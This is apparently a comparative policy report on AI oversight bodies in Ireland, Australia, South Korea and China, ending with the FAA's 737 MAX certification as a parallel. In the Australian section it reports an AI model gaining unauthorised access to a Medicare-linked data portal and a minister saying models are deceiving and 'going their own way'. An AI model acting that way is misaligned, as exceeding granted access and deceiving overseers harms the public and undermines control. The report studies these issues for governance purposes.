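The first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The first chair is Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland's AI Office* (2026). The other board members include two professors, an executive from the image company Shutterstock and someone from the enterprise department. Having a member from the department may help the Office get things done, but it makes it harder for the board to stay independent of the minister.

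The Office's leaders have more protection than those of Britain's AI Security Institute. A minister can dismiss a board member only on a ground listed in the statute. Abolishing the Office would take another act of parliament, but its budget has no such protection.

### The sector regulators' powers

Ireland has 15 national authorities for the AI Act, according to The Irish Times (2026). They include the Data Protection Commission, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator and the Marine Survey Office. The Health Service Executive, which runs public hospitals, is also included and may have to police AI tools that its own staff use.

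Their inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, demand passwords and buy AI products under a false identity. With a court warrant, they can also enter premises to help the Commission with a joint investigation. This power could be useful to the Commission because, as the Irish government has often pointed out, many of the leading model developers have offices in Ireland.

An inspector who suspects a breach can serve a contravention notice, which may require the company to fix, withdraw or destroy a product. The notice takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or a judge has confirmed it. A prohibition notice is stronger and can take effect as soon as the company receives it. An inspector can use one against a banned practice or against any product that poses a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The regulator does not need to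 show that a risky product has broken a rule.

Obstructing an inspector can bring a €250,000 fine and five years in prison, but ignoring a prohibition notice carries at most a €5,000 fine, six months in prison or both. A regulator would therefore ask the High Court to order a rich company to comply, and would seek a much larger administrative fine if the company had also broken the AI Act.

Imposing such a fine takes months. With the regulator's consent, the inspector refers the case to an independent adjudicator, whom the Office assigns by rota so that neither side can choose who hears it. The company gets at least 30 working days to respond. If the adjudicator finds a breach, the regulator has 14 working days to adopt or reject the finding, and the company then has 28 working days to appeal. Those periods alone add up to about 14 weeks. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer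 Protection Commission have their own procedures, so Ireland has three different procedures for imposing fines under the same EU law.

### Accountability, clause by clause

| Section | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The minister can direct the Office to follow government policy on AI, and must send each direction to both houses of parliament | Neither house has a power under the section to cancel a direction |
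| 28 | Parliament receives the board's reasons for dismissing a chief executive | No similar duty covers the minister's dismissal of a board member |
| 32 | The chief executive must answer the Public Accounts Committee on spending, efficiency and how the Office judges its own effectiveness | No opinions on the merits of government policy |
| 33 | The chief executive must appear before other committees on request | General administration only, with no opinions on policy and nothing that is before a court |
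| 38 | The Office publishes a strategy statement every three years | The minister can dictate its form |
| 39 | The state auditor examines the accounts, which then go to parliament | Mainly a check on money |
| 40 | The Office publishes an annual report | The Office chooses what to include unless the minister directs otherwise |
| 71, 72 and 77 | Companies can appeal to a court against regulators' notices and seizures | An appeal does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice |
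| 107 to 114 | Companies can appeal to the High Court against a fine, and no fine takes effect until the court confirms it | The court can annul a decision only for serious error or unfair procedure |
| 139 | The public can request records under freedom-of-information law | Only records about general administration |

The minister cannot use the power of direction to control how the Office coordinates regulators, supports joint investigations, provides experts or handles adjudication. This protects most of the enforcement work, but on a plain reading, a direction could still affect how the Office deals with complaints or keeps the incident register.

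The Office's first annual report is not due until the end of June 2028, almost seven months after the first high-risk rules begin to apply. Section 40 makes the report cover 2027 as well as 2026, because the Office will have existed for only five months by the end of 2026. A parliamentary committee that wanted to know sooner whether the regulators were ready would have to question Byrne directly.

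A committee questioning Byrne might not get a full answer. Irish statutes often forbid the heads of public bodies to criticise government policy before a committee, which keeps them out of party politics. Byrne could say how many experts he had and what they were doing. But if he thought the government had been wrong to divide the work among 15 regulators, the ban would probably stop him from saying so, though few people would be better placed to judge. Because the regulators decide the cases, a committee investigating a particular failure would have to question the regulator responsible.

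### One regulator or many

Sector regulators know where AI can hurt people. A medical device regulator already understands how hospitals use scanning software and the harm a missed tumour can do. A new AI regulator would have to learn this, probably by hiring from the device regulator. Existing bodies also have inspectors, lawyers and working relationships with companies. The Irish government cited its "existing regulatory experience" as the reason for its choice.

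Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, expects other countries to divide AI oversight among several regulators too. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he said an earlier Canadian bill would have created one regulator for a broad range of AI. He doubted that Canada or many other countries were still pursuing that approach, and thought regulators would instead be "more targeted at the types of AI they oversee".

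This was mostly a prediction. Owen himself favoured having an online harms regulator oversee the AI products people use in daily life, because the risk assessments and transparency duties designed for social media would suit those products. He thought emergencies involved very different risks and needed separate treatment. His testimony therefore supports specialised regulators for consumer products, but it does not show that they could handle a dangerous frontier model.

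One argument for a single regulator is that skilled staff are scarce, and 15 authorities cannot each hire a good team. A single regulator could also interpret the rules consistently, and parliament would have one person to hold responsible. IoD Ireland's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint* warns that a company working in several sectors may face several authorities, each with its own "institutional culture and supervisory approach". For example, if a hospital used AI to choose between job applicants, the employment and data protection regulators could both have reason to investigate. Some dangers may also not clearly belong to any one sector, so each authority could reasonably assume that another was responsible.

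Ireland's AI Office coordinates the country's AI regulators. It must run a forum for them, and they can sign agreements under which one holds off while another investigates. Sharing the Office's experts should save money and spread knowledge, and a guaranteed budget for those experts would let every regulator rely on them. If two regulators interpret a rule differently, the Office can bring them together but cannot impose an interpretation.

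For AI products, the argument for having many regulators is stronger than the argument for having one, provided that the coordinator has enough staff. It is much weaker for frontier models, whose dangers are not confined to one industry. Ireland can divide the work because the Commission is already the single regulator for models. A country outside the EU that copied only Ireland's part of this arrangement would have nobody with power over the models themselves, and Britain is now close to that position.

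### The test scenario

Irish authorities would have little influence over the release. If the Office received a complaint about the developer's own chatbot, it could pass the complaint to the EU AI Office, which would decide what to do.

An Irish regulator could use a prohibition notice to stop a local company from selling a product built on the new model, if the product fell within the regulator's sector and an inspector reasonably suspected that it posed a risk. The notice would take effect on the day the company received it. The company would have seven working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. Meanwhile, the developer could keep selling the model to other customers.

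The inspector could also order the company to tell the people affected, or the public, about the notice. This might alert other businesses to the danger, although the notice would concern only one product.

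## Australia: new AI bodies whose powers are still undefined

In 2026 Australia opened an AI Safety Institute, added an Office of AI to the Prime Minister's department and announced an AI safety regulator. None of the three appears to have any legal power over developers yet. The institute can test models and give advice, the Office is designing standards, and the regulator has not been set up.

### From guardrails to existing laws and back

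Ed Husic, the industry minister until May 2025, wanted mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Companies that supplied or used AI in high-impact settings would have had basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency. The plan followed two and a half years of consultation, which had found existing laws inadequate. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Fraser (2026) complains that the government abandoned the plan with almost no explanation after Tim Ayres replaced Husic.

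Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute, modelled on Britain's, in November 2025. In the National AI Plan, published the next month, they said Australia would rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidance. In February 2026 they scrapped an expert advisory body that had taken 15 months and A$200,000 to convene.

The policy changed again on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to legislate national standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and a bill would reach Parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives* reported that he promised a "world-first" national framework, although the EU and South Korea already had binding AI laws.

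Five days later the Australian Government published five consumer safety priorities and divided them among several ministers:

- The communications minister would legislate a digital duty of care, under which AI companies would have to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance.
- The attorney-general would consult on a second round of privacy reform.
- The employment minister would pursue AI safety at work through an existing forum of government, employers and unions.
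- Ministers would examine consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses personal data to set each customer's price.
- They would also write a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Most of these were old policies. The government had committed to a duty of care in late 2024. In July 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt, a government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, had recommended action on automated decisions. Fraser asks who will make the priorities fit together, a fair question because each minister is responsible for only one part.

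The duty of care has made the most progress and is now a bill, which the House of Representatives has amended. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers the bill's provisions on seriously harmful material, risk assessments, age checks and protections for children. These provisions suit chatbots and social media better than a model that can break into company networks.

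| Body or plan | Mandate | Money and staff | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Test models, support regulators and help shape safe development | About A$29 million over four years; Kate Conroy is its head | Ministers set it up under the National AI Plan |
| Office of AI | Coordinate the design of the standards and AI work across government | Unclear | Part of the Prime Minister's department |
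| Consumer safety priorities | Five areas under several ministers | No single budget or team | Existing laws and new bills |
| National AI standards | Data centres, creators' rights and frontier training | Unclear | Bill due in early 2027 |
| AI safety regulator | Enforce safety and security standards for frontier developers | Unclear | Legislation still to come |

### What ministers and others said the institute would do

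The Australian Government's November 2025 announcement described an advisory role for the institute. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said it would work directly with regulators and help identify future risks so that the government could respond. The Queenslander's headline, *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, went further than the announcement, under which the institute could identify risks but others would have to manage them.

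Charlton gave a fuller account in July 2026 at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney. He warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" and called the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, lists the three tasks he set out:

1. Analyse and test new models.
2. Help regulators and agencies respond to new capabilities, risks and harms.
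3. Shape the development, use and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

The institute had begun some of this work. It was working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what happens when AI agents interact without supervision. It was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on how to make AI systems act in line with their users' goals and values.

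Charlton had shifted emphasis from advising regulators to testing models that might deceive people, but the institute's legal position had not changed. It has no evident power to obtain an unreleased model, so it must ask the developer for access, as its British counterpart does. Otherwise it can test the model only after release, when the public, including criminals, can already use it.

The institute can't order a company to do anything, and Australia has no frontier safety rules for a company to break, so it would be wrong to call the institute a watchdog that ensures compliance. There is similar confusion about the proposed regulator. White's headline, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, suggests that the regulator is starting work, and a caption calls it "newly formed", though the article itself refers to plans. The Straits Times' *Australia to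 adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) more accurately said that Australia "would establish" one.

### Why the description matters

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Charlton described the national testing capability in July, after the breach but before OpenAI disclosed it in September.

Someone who believed the institute policed AI companies would probably blame Conroy for missing it. She could reply that no law required OpenAI to tell her. Ministers had decided not to give the institute that power and had dropped the guardrails. Overstating the institute's powers makes those decisions harder to see. It may also reduce the pressure for a law, since members of parliament who think someone already enforces the rules have less reason to ask for an enforcer.

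A more exact description would let Parliament direct each question to the person responsible. Conroy can answer for the quality of the institute's tests and how quickly it warns ministers. Ministers have to answer for how they respond to those warnings and whether developers may ignore them.

### The regulator announced in November

Albanese announced the regulator on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), it would oversee all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose "significant penalties". White adds that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing information about their safety frameworks.

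Neither account mentions an approval power or a stop order. If the final law includes neither, the regulator could punish a developer for refusing a test but might be unable to stop it from releasing a model that had failed one. "Independent evaluation" could mean either that government testers obtain the model or that the developer hires an assessor, as very large developers would under the FRONTIER Act in the United States.

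The plan covers more companies than the government's first proposals. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that a consultation paper in September dealt with data centres of 30 megawatts or more and with safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. Conditions on training in Australia would not bind a developer that trained its models in the United States and only sold them to Australians. It is unclear whether the standards bill or a separate one will create the regulator.

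On the same day, the government released a rapid review of its arrangements for AI cyber breaches, which it had commissioned after OpenAI's disclosure. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, but one was only to consider mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. He has now promised mandatory reporting but has agreed only to consider criminal penalties.

Jonathan Reynolds's loss-of-access argument against a British testing law should worry Australia even more, because it has fewer than 30 million people. Albanese promised compulsory evaluation anyway. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to leave over a reporting duty, though Kwon might have been much less supportive of a compulsory test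 before each launch.

### The Joint Select Committee's advice

Both houses of Parliament appointed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August and gave it until 30 November to report. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the committee was to focus on innovation, productivity, barriers to using AI, Australian capability and skills. It was also to review whether existing laws were adequate on subjects from copyright to national security. Frontier safety was a small part of this broad mandate.

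The Medicare breach made safety more prominent. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises. The committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

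The second idea would give Australia bargaining power, because a company that wants land and electricity for a large data centre has a reason to accept testing in return. This fits the government's aim of having AI investment "on Australia's terms", as Ayres put it in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. But the agencies would have no leverage over a developer that trained its models elsewhere.

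The letter also caused an argument about the committee's independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator was worried about interference. If true, this would be serious, because the committee was bipartisan, with a co-chair from the opposition, and ministers should not edit advice from the people who are supposed to scrutinise them.

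In its final report, published in November, the committee made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, they include an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a new parliamentary committee dedicated to AI. In October the members had suggested that a continuing inquiry could also carry out rapid reviews of new regulation. Such reviews could be valuable because either house can disallow most of the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, but parliamentarians need to understand a technical rule before deciding whether to reject it.

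These recommendations focus more on who should oversee the regulator than on what its statutory objectives should be. Those objectives would matter a great deal, because the national standards may cover electricity, water, creators' rights and national security as well as dangerous models. Parliament could avoid a long, unranked list of objectives by giving the regulator one main objective, such as preventing serious harm from frontier models, and leaving data centres and copyright to other bodies.

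The government does not seem to have responded to the final report yet. An earlier Senate committee on AI finished its work in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later. With a similar delay now, the standards bill would reach Parliament long before the response.

### Existing laws or a stronger institute

In its April response, the government compared AI to electricity because both have uses throughout the economy. It argues, as Britain does, that existing laws and regulators can deal with most uses of AI. The Treasury concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was broadly fit to deal with AI.

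Changing an existing law can also be quicker than creating a new regulator. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This duty will take effect before the government has introduced its standards bill. Neely points out that it applies even if a person reviews the program's output.

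Australia's approach is also weakest on frontier models. The comparison with electricity leaves room for rules on the models themselves, since governments regulate power stations and wiring as well as appliances. The Medicare breach exposed a gap in Australian criminal law. Unauthorised access to a computer is already a crime, but prosecutors would normally have to prove that a person intended it, which is difficult when an AI agent chose the steps itself.

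Fraser, who studies law and accountability at Queensland University of Technology, wants the institute to have a clearer remit, more money, greater independence and stronger powers to hold AI companies to account. He also wants the government to explain how the institute relates to the Office of AI. He wrote in July, before Albanese announced the regulator. If the regulator gets the powers, the institute may not need them, but his other requests still stand. Ministers set up both the institute and the Office, and no known statute protects the findings or leadership of either.

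Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, focuses on the institute's budget, which she puts at A$29.4 million over four years. Fraser gives A$29.9 million. Either figure comes to about A$7.4 million a year. Weatherall's figures work out at about A$10 million a year for Canada and A$11 million for Singapore, and Britain allocated around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. The American think tank IFP estimates that a limited testing centre would cost US$26 million a year, several times the Australian budget.

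Conroy plans to cover frontier risks as well as immediate harms, particularly those to vulnerable Australians. Immediate harms include deepfakes, voice-cloning scams and chatbots that isolate teenagers. The British institute has far more money and still narrowed its mandate in 2025. On its present budget, the Australian institute will probably have to narrow its mandate too, or rely on other countries' tests of frontier models and spend its own money on harms that Australian regulators can act on.

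More money would not settle who is in charge. Matulionyte, a legal scholar at Macquarie University, wrote after Albanese's July speech that nobody yet knew how, or how well, the government would keep its promise to protect creators. Until ministers publish a bill, nobody will know how, or how well, the regulator would work either.

### The test scenario

The AI Safety Institute could test the model before release only if the developer agreed, and it could not delay the launch or fine anyone. Under the plan Albanese announced in November, the developer would have to allow an independent evaluation or risk a penalty. He has not clearly promised a power to stop the release or said how a developer could appeal. The duty to report incidents might not cover a test result, so the companies at risk might not be told anything before day 30.

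## South Korea and China: government departments as AI regulators

South Korea and China both leave AI regulation to a government department that writes and enforces the detailed rules. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to correct breaches of the AI Basic Act, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep an AI service from the Chinese public until it has approved the service. An elected legislature and independent courts can check the Korean ministry, while the CAC answers mainly to the Communist Party.

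A department can start work quickly when an AI law passes, but a minister who wants the national AI industry to grow also decides whether to investigate its companies.

### The Korean ministry's powers

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to one, during a political crisis over the president's declaration of martial law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purposes, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), include protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness", without ranking them. Promotion takes up more of the text than regulation. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles (2026), 17 deal with developing AI technology and industry, and six impose duties on businesses.

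Article 40 lets the ministry open an investigation when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that officials can inspect a company's premises, read its records and compel it to hand over data. If they find a breach, they can order the company to stop or correct it. Asia Economy reported that the ministry added Article 40 to the bill at a subcommittee meeting, and that the subcommittee dealt with the article in one day.

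The consequences of a breach vary:

| Article | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI | A fine |
| 31 | Label AI-generated output | A corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| 32 | Manage the risks of the largest models | A corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| 34 | Manage risks, explain results and keep a human in charge of high-impact AI | A corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it |
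| 35 | Try to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights | None |
| 36 | Appoint a local representative, for certain foreign companies | A fine |

High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as hiring, medical devices and nuclear power. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) points out that breaking the high-impact rules brings no immediate fine. The same is true of the safety duties for the largest models. A developer could skip its risk assessment and avoid a fine by complying once the ministry notices. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines for the original breach.

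Prabhakar and colleagues gave the Act the top mark for legal status. That mark requires strong penalties, and 30 million won is not a strong penalty for a large developer.

South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has taken firmer action against an AI service. In February 2025 it announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Its concern was privacy, so the precedent would be of little use against a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

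### The test for frontier models

Article 32 requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report to the minister on how they have done all this. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets three conditions. A system must meet all of them, as Digital Today notes:

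- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The last two conditions call for judgement, so a developer could exceed the computing threshold and still argue that the duties do not apply to it. A developer that disputes a test result showing that its model is dangerous would have a reason to argue this.

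Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, found that no Korean model had yet reached the computing threshold. Outside estimates put a few American models above it, including Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations. In practice, the Korean safety duties therefore apply mainly to foreign companies. Park says the South Korean government has carefully considered the views of large American technology firms because it values the alliance with the United States, wants to avoid a trade dispute and needs access to the firms' technology. Jonathan Reynolds also gave the need for access to American firms' technology as a reason for rejecting a British testing law.

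Park also wants the government to reconsider the training-compute threshold of 10^26, because models increasingly gain ability from the computation they use while answering, which the threshold does not count. The government could lower the threshold by decree, which US officials could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which began work in November 2024, before the Act passed, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. It researches AI risks, and the ministry assigned it to draft the guideline on the Article 32 duties. Only the ministry can investigate a company or issue an order. This separates technical advice from enforcement, as the British Commons committee's plan would, but Park counts the institute among the ministry's subordinate agencies, so it is not independent.

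### A year without fines

In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, proposed delaying enforcement of the Act by three years. The committee did not support her. That October, when members questioned the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, she urged him to relax the rules on investigations and fines. He replied that start-ups felt "significant pressure" and that he was considering a grace period, Asia Economy reported.

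The ministry announced in January 2026 that it would impose no fines for at least a year and would investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. This gave companies part of what the committee had declined to give them by law. A short delay was reasonable, since the ministry published its final guidelines only on the day the Act took effect. But the ministry could also extend the delay, and the people the Act protects have no obvious way to stop it from doing so.

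The ministry has also narrowed the Act through its guidelines. The Act protects "users", and under the guidelines these include companies that use AI in their own business, which many people had expected the Act to regulate. If a developer sells recruitment software to a factory and the software wrongly rejects an applicant, the developer's main duties, on the ministry's reading, are to the factory. The applicant is protected mostly by the impact assessment, and there is no penalty for failing to do one. The EU's Act would require both the developer and the factory to protect the applicant.

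Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral critic. In 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU, and he sits on the presidential council for AI strategy, which has told the ministry to amend the Act. Civil society groups, by contrast, have criticised the law for regulating too little, but they and Park agree that it does not adequately protect people affected by AI.

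### Changes to the Korean Act

The amendments that have passed so far mostly promote AI:

- The first, which the Assembly approved in December 2025, reorganised the presidential council and encouraged public bodies to use AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that some parts took effect in January 2026 and the rest in July.
- A later amendment requires data built with government funding for training AI to go into a shared public hub, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

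Companies still complained in July that they could not tell which systems counted as high-impact, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported.

Members of the Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Another, from the opposition member Kim Sung-won, would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim's bill comes closest to filling the gap in the present law, because officials could act against a dangerous model without first finding that its developer had broken a rule.

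The ministry is preparing its own changes. In March it set up a 50-person review group, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller group began turning their ideas into draft articles, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). Where the panels disagree sharply, officials may draft two versions of an article. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026.

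### China's filing system

China has no single AI law. Instead, the CAC and other departments have issued rules on particular technologies. Park lists four sets that took effect between 2022 and 2025, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI output.

The rules on generative AI, known as the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any generative service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The process has four main steps:

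1. **Self-testing.** The company tests its model against a technical standard. The 2024 version required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones.
2. **Submission.** The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
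3. **Official review.** The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model itself. It then passes the case to the national CAC, which makes the final decision.
4. **Publication.** The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

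Although the process is called "filing", it gives the CAC an approval power, because a company that launches before the CAC accepts its filing breaks the rules. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision, so a company has little control over how long officials take, as with the informal US controls on model releases. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of approved services launched.

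The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It can order an unregistered service to suspend operations and have internet companies block a foreign one. In 2025 it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and unregistered services were among the targets. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products by June.

### Content control and frontier risks

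The tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. The 2024 standard listed 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy matters. Some of these tests protect users in ways that would be familiar in other countries. But none of the five groups covers whether a model can break into a company's network or escape its developer's control.

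The Interim Measures also exempt models that their developers do not offer to the Chinese public, so a company can train and use a powerful model internally without filing it. They do not clearly apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights, either. These are large gaps for frontier safety, especially because Chinese developers publish many of their models.

Officials and researchers in China do discuss frontier risks. In 2024, a government-backed standards committee published a voluntary framework that covers loss of control and help with weapons. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further, recommending tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a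 former deputy head of the CAC. The report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no computing threshold, so its proposals could cover a dangerous model below South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations. However, the report does not represent any government's position, and Chinese developers are not required to follow it.

China may adopt binding rules later. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could apply to training and internal use, which the filing system does not cover. It is unclear whether the government means a single AI law or more rules on particular technologies. Before the announcement, Park considered a comprehensive law unlikely.

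### Accountability in Seoul and Beijing

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| What officials publish | The decree, guidelines and drafts for consultation | The rules, the technical standard and the names of registered services |
| Who can question them | A National Assembly committee | Party and government superiors and, in theory, the National People's Congress |
| What courts can do | Cancel a sanction or reject the ministry's reading of the Act | Cancel some penalties, but not the CAC's rules or a party decision |
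| Who is in charge | The science minister, under an elected president | The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs |

The Korean Assembly's formal powers are stronger than its oversight in practice. One committee handles both science and broadcasting, and disputes over who controls the public broadcasters take up much of its attention. Park notes that 11 of its 20 members used to be journalists and only three had a background in science or technology. The committee can still influence the details. Its chair had the ministry require a visible or audible notice on AI-generated content that people download, in addition to a hidden digital marker. Park thinks the notice is unnecessary, but companies know that the chair asked for it.

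The ministry's AI guidelines do not bind judges, so a company or a rejected job applicant could ask a court to interpret the Act differently. Korean courts have already overruled a similar regulator. In 2023 the Supreme Court cancelled the communications regulator's sanctions against Facebook because the law did not prohibit the company from rerouting its Korean traffic in a way that slowed the service.

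The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a state regulator and the office of a party commission, so the staff who review chatbots work for the same organisation that carries out the party's policy on information. The National People's Congress formally supervises the government, but it does not question regulators as an independent legislature would. A company can sue over a penalty, though few would want a public dispute with the department that must approve their next product. The public can see which services the CAC has approved, but not which ones it refused or why.

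China's system gives officials a strong reason to avoid an embarrassing failure, because their superiors can dismiss them. This protects the public only when the party also regards the failure as serious. An official is likely to suffer more for approving a chatbot that criticises Xi than for approving one that gives bad medical advice.

### The case for each system

The Korean ministry describes its approach as "minimum necessary regulation". It says few systems yet fall under the strictest rules, which prepare for future risks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised the decision to spend the first year on guidance rather than punishment and called it a useful example for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS would benefit from lenient rules elsewhere, so its praise is weak evidence on its own. A better argument is that South Korea now has a statute, investigators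 and reporting duties that it can strengthen later, while Britain still has none of these for frontier models. But strengthening them depends on the government ending the grace period and raising the penalties.

Defenders of China's approach say that narrow rules let the government respond quickly to each new technology, and that checking a service before launch prevents harm that a later fine could not undo. China has also built a large and competitive AI industry under the filing system, which weakens the claim that any approval power would stop development. Both points have some merit. But the system is fast partly because nobody can make the government explain its decisions, so a country with independent courts and a free press would have to accept more delay if it copied the system. It would also have to replace most of the tests, because they measure political acceptability far more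 closely than danger.

### The test scenario

The developer's turnover of 20 billion euros far exceeds 1 trillion won (about US$662 million), one of South Korea's thresholds for appointing a local representative, according to the International Trade Administration. If the developer had no office in the country, the ministry could deal with that representative. The ministry could demand data about the disputed test, but the law does not clearly entitle it to the model itself.

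To delay the release, the ministry would have to show that the model met all three conditions in the decree and that the developer had failed to manage the model's risks. The developer would reply that it had assessed the hacking risk and disagreed with the testers. During the grace period, the ministry might not investigate, since nobody would have suffered harm by day 10.

If the ministry issued an order and the developer defied it, the maximum fine would equal about half a minute of the developer's turnover. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is more than 30,000 times larger. Even a new fine every day for a year, if the law allowed that, would cost the developer less than €8 million. The ministry's influence would come mainly from publicity and the developer's wish to keep good relations with the government. The developer could challenge the order in court. No rule would require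 the ministry to warn the companies at risk.

In China, the developer could not lawfully offer the model to the public on day 30 unless the CAC had already accepted its filing. The CAC would not need to prove the testers right, because it could leave the filing undecided. If the developer launched anyway, the CAC could have the service blocked and punish any local partner. The developer could try to sue over a formal penalty, but would have much less to challenge if the CAC had never issued a decision.

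The finding might matter less than the scenario assumes, because the filing tests do not focus on hacking ability. A model could pass them by giving politically acceptable answers and still be able to break into company networks. The CAC could privately warn other departments and state-owned companies of the danger, and would have no duty to tell anyone else.

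## The US aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation safety in the United States. Nobody can sell a new aircraft design there until the FAA approves it, and the agency can ground a model that is already flying. It had both powers when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

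AI regulators are too new to show whether their accountability works. The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and South Korea's ministry has not yet fined anyone. The 737 MAX case has a much fuller record, including internal emails, staff surveys, several audits and a reform law whose effects auditors have partly measured. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the checking, and many AI proposals similarly rely on assessments by developers or assessors they pay.

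### Delegated certification

In delegated certification, a regulator authorises a company's employees to decide on its behalf whether a product meets official requirements. The FAA has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years. It set up the present system for companies in 2005, and it works like this:

1. The FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who act for the agency. During the MAX project these employees were known as authorised representatives.
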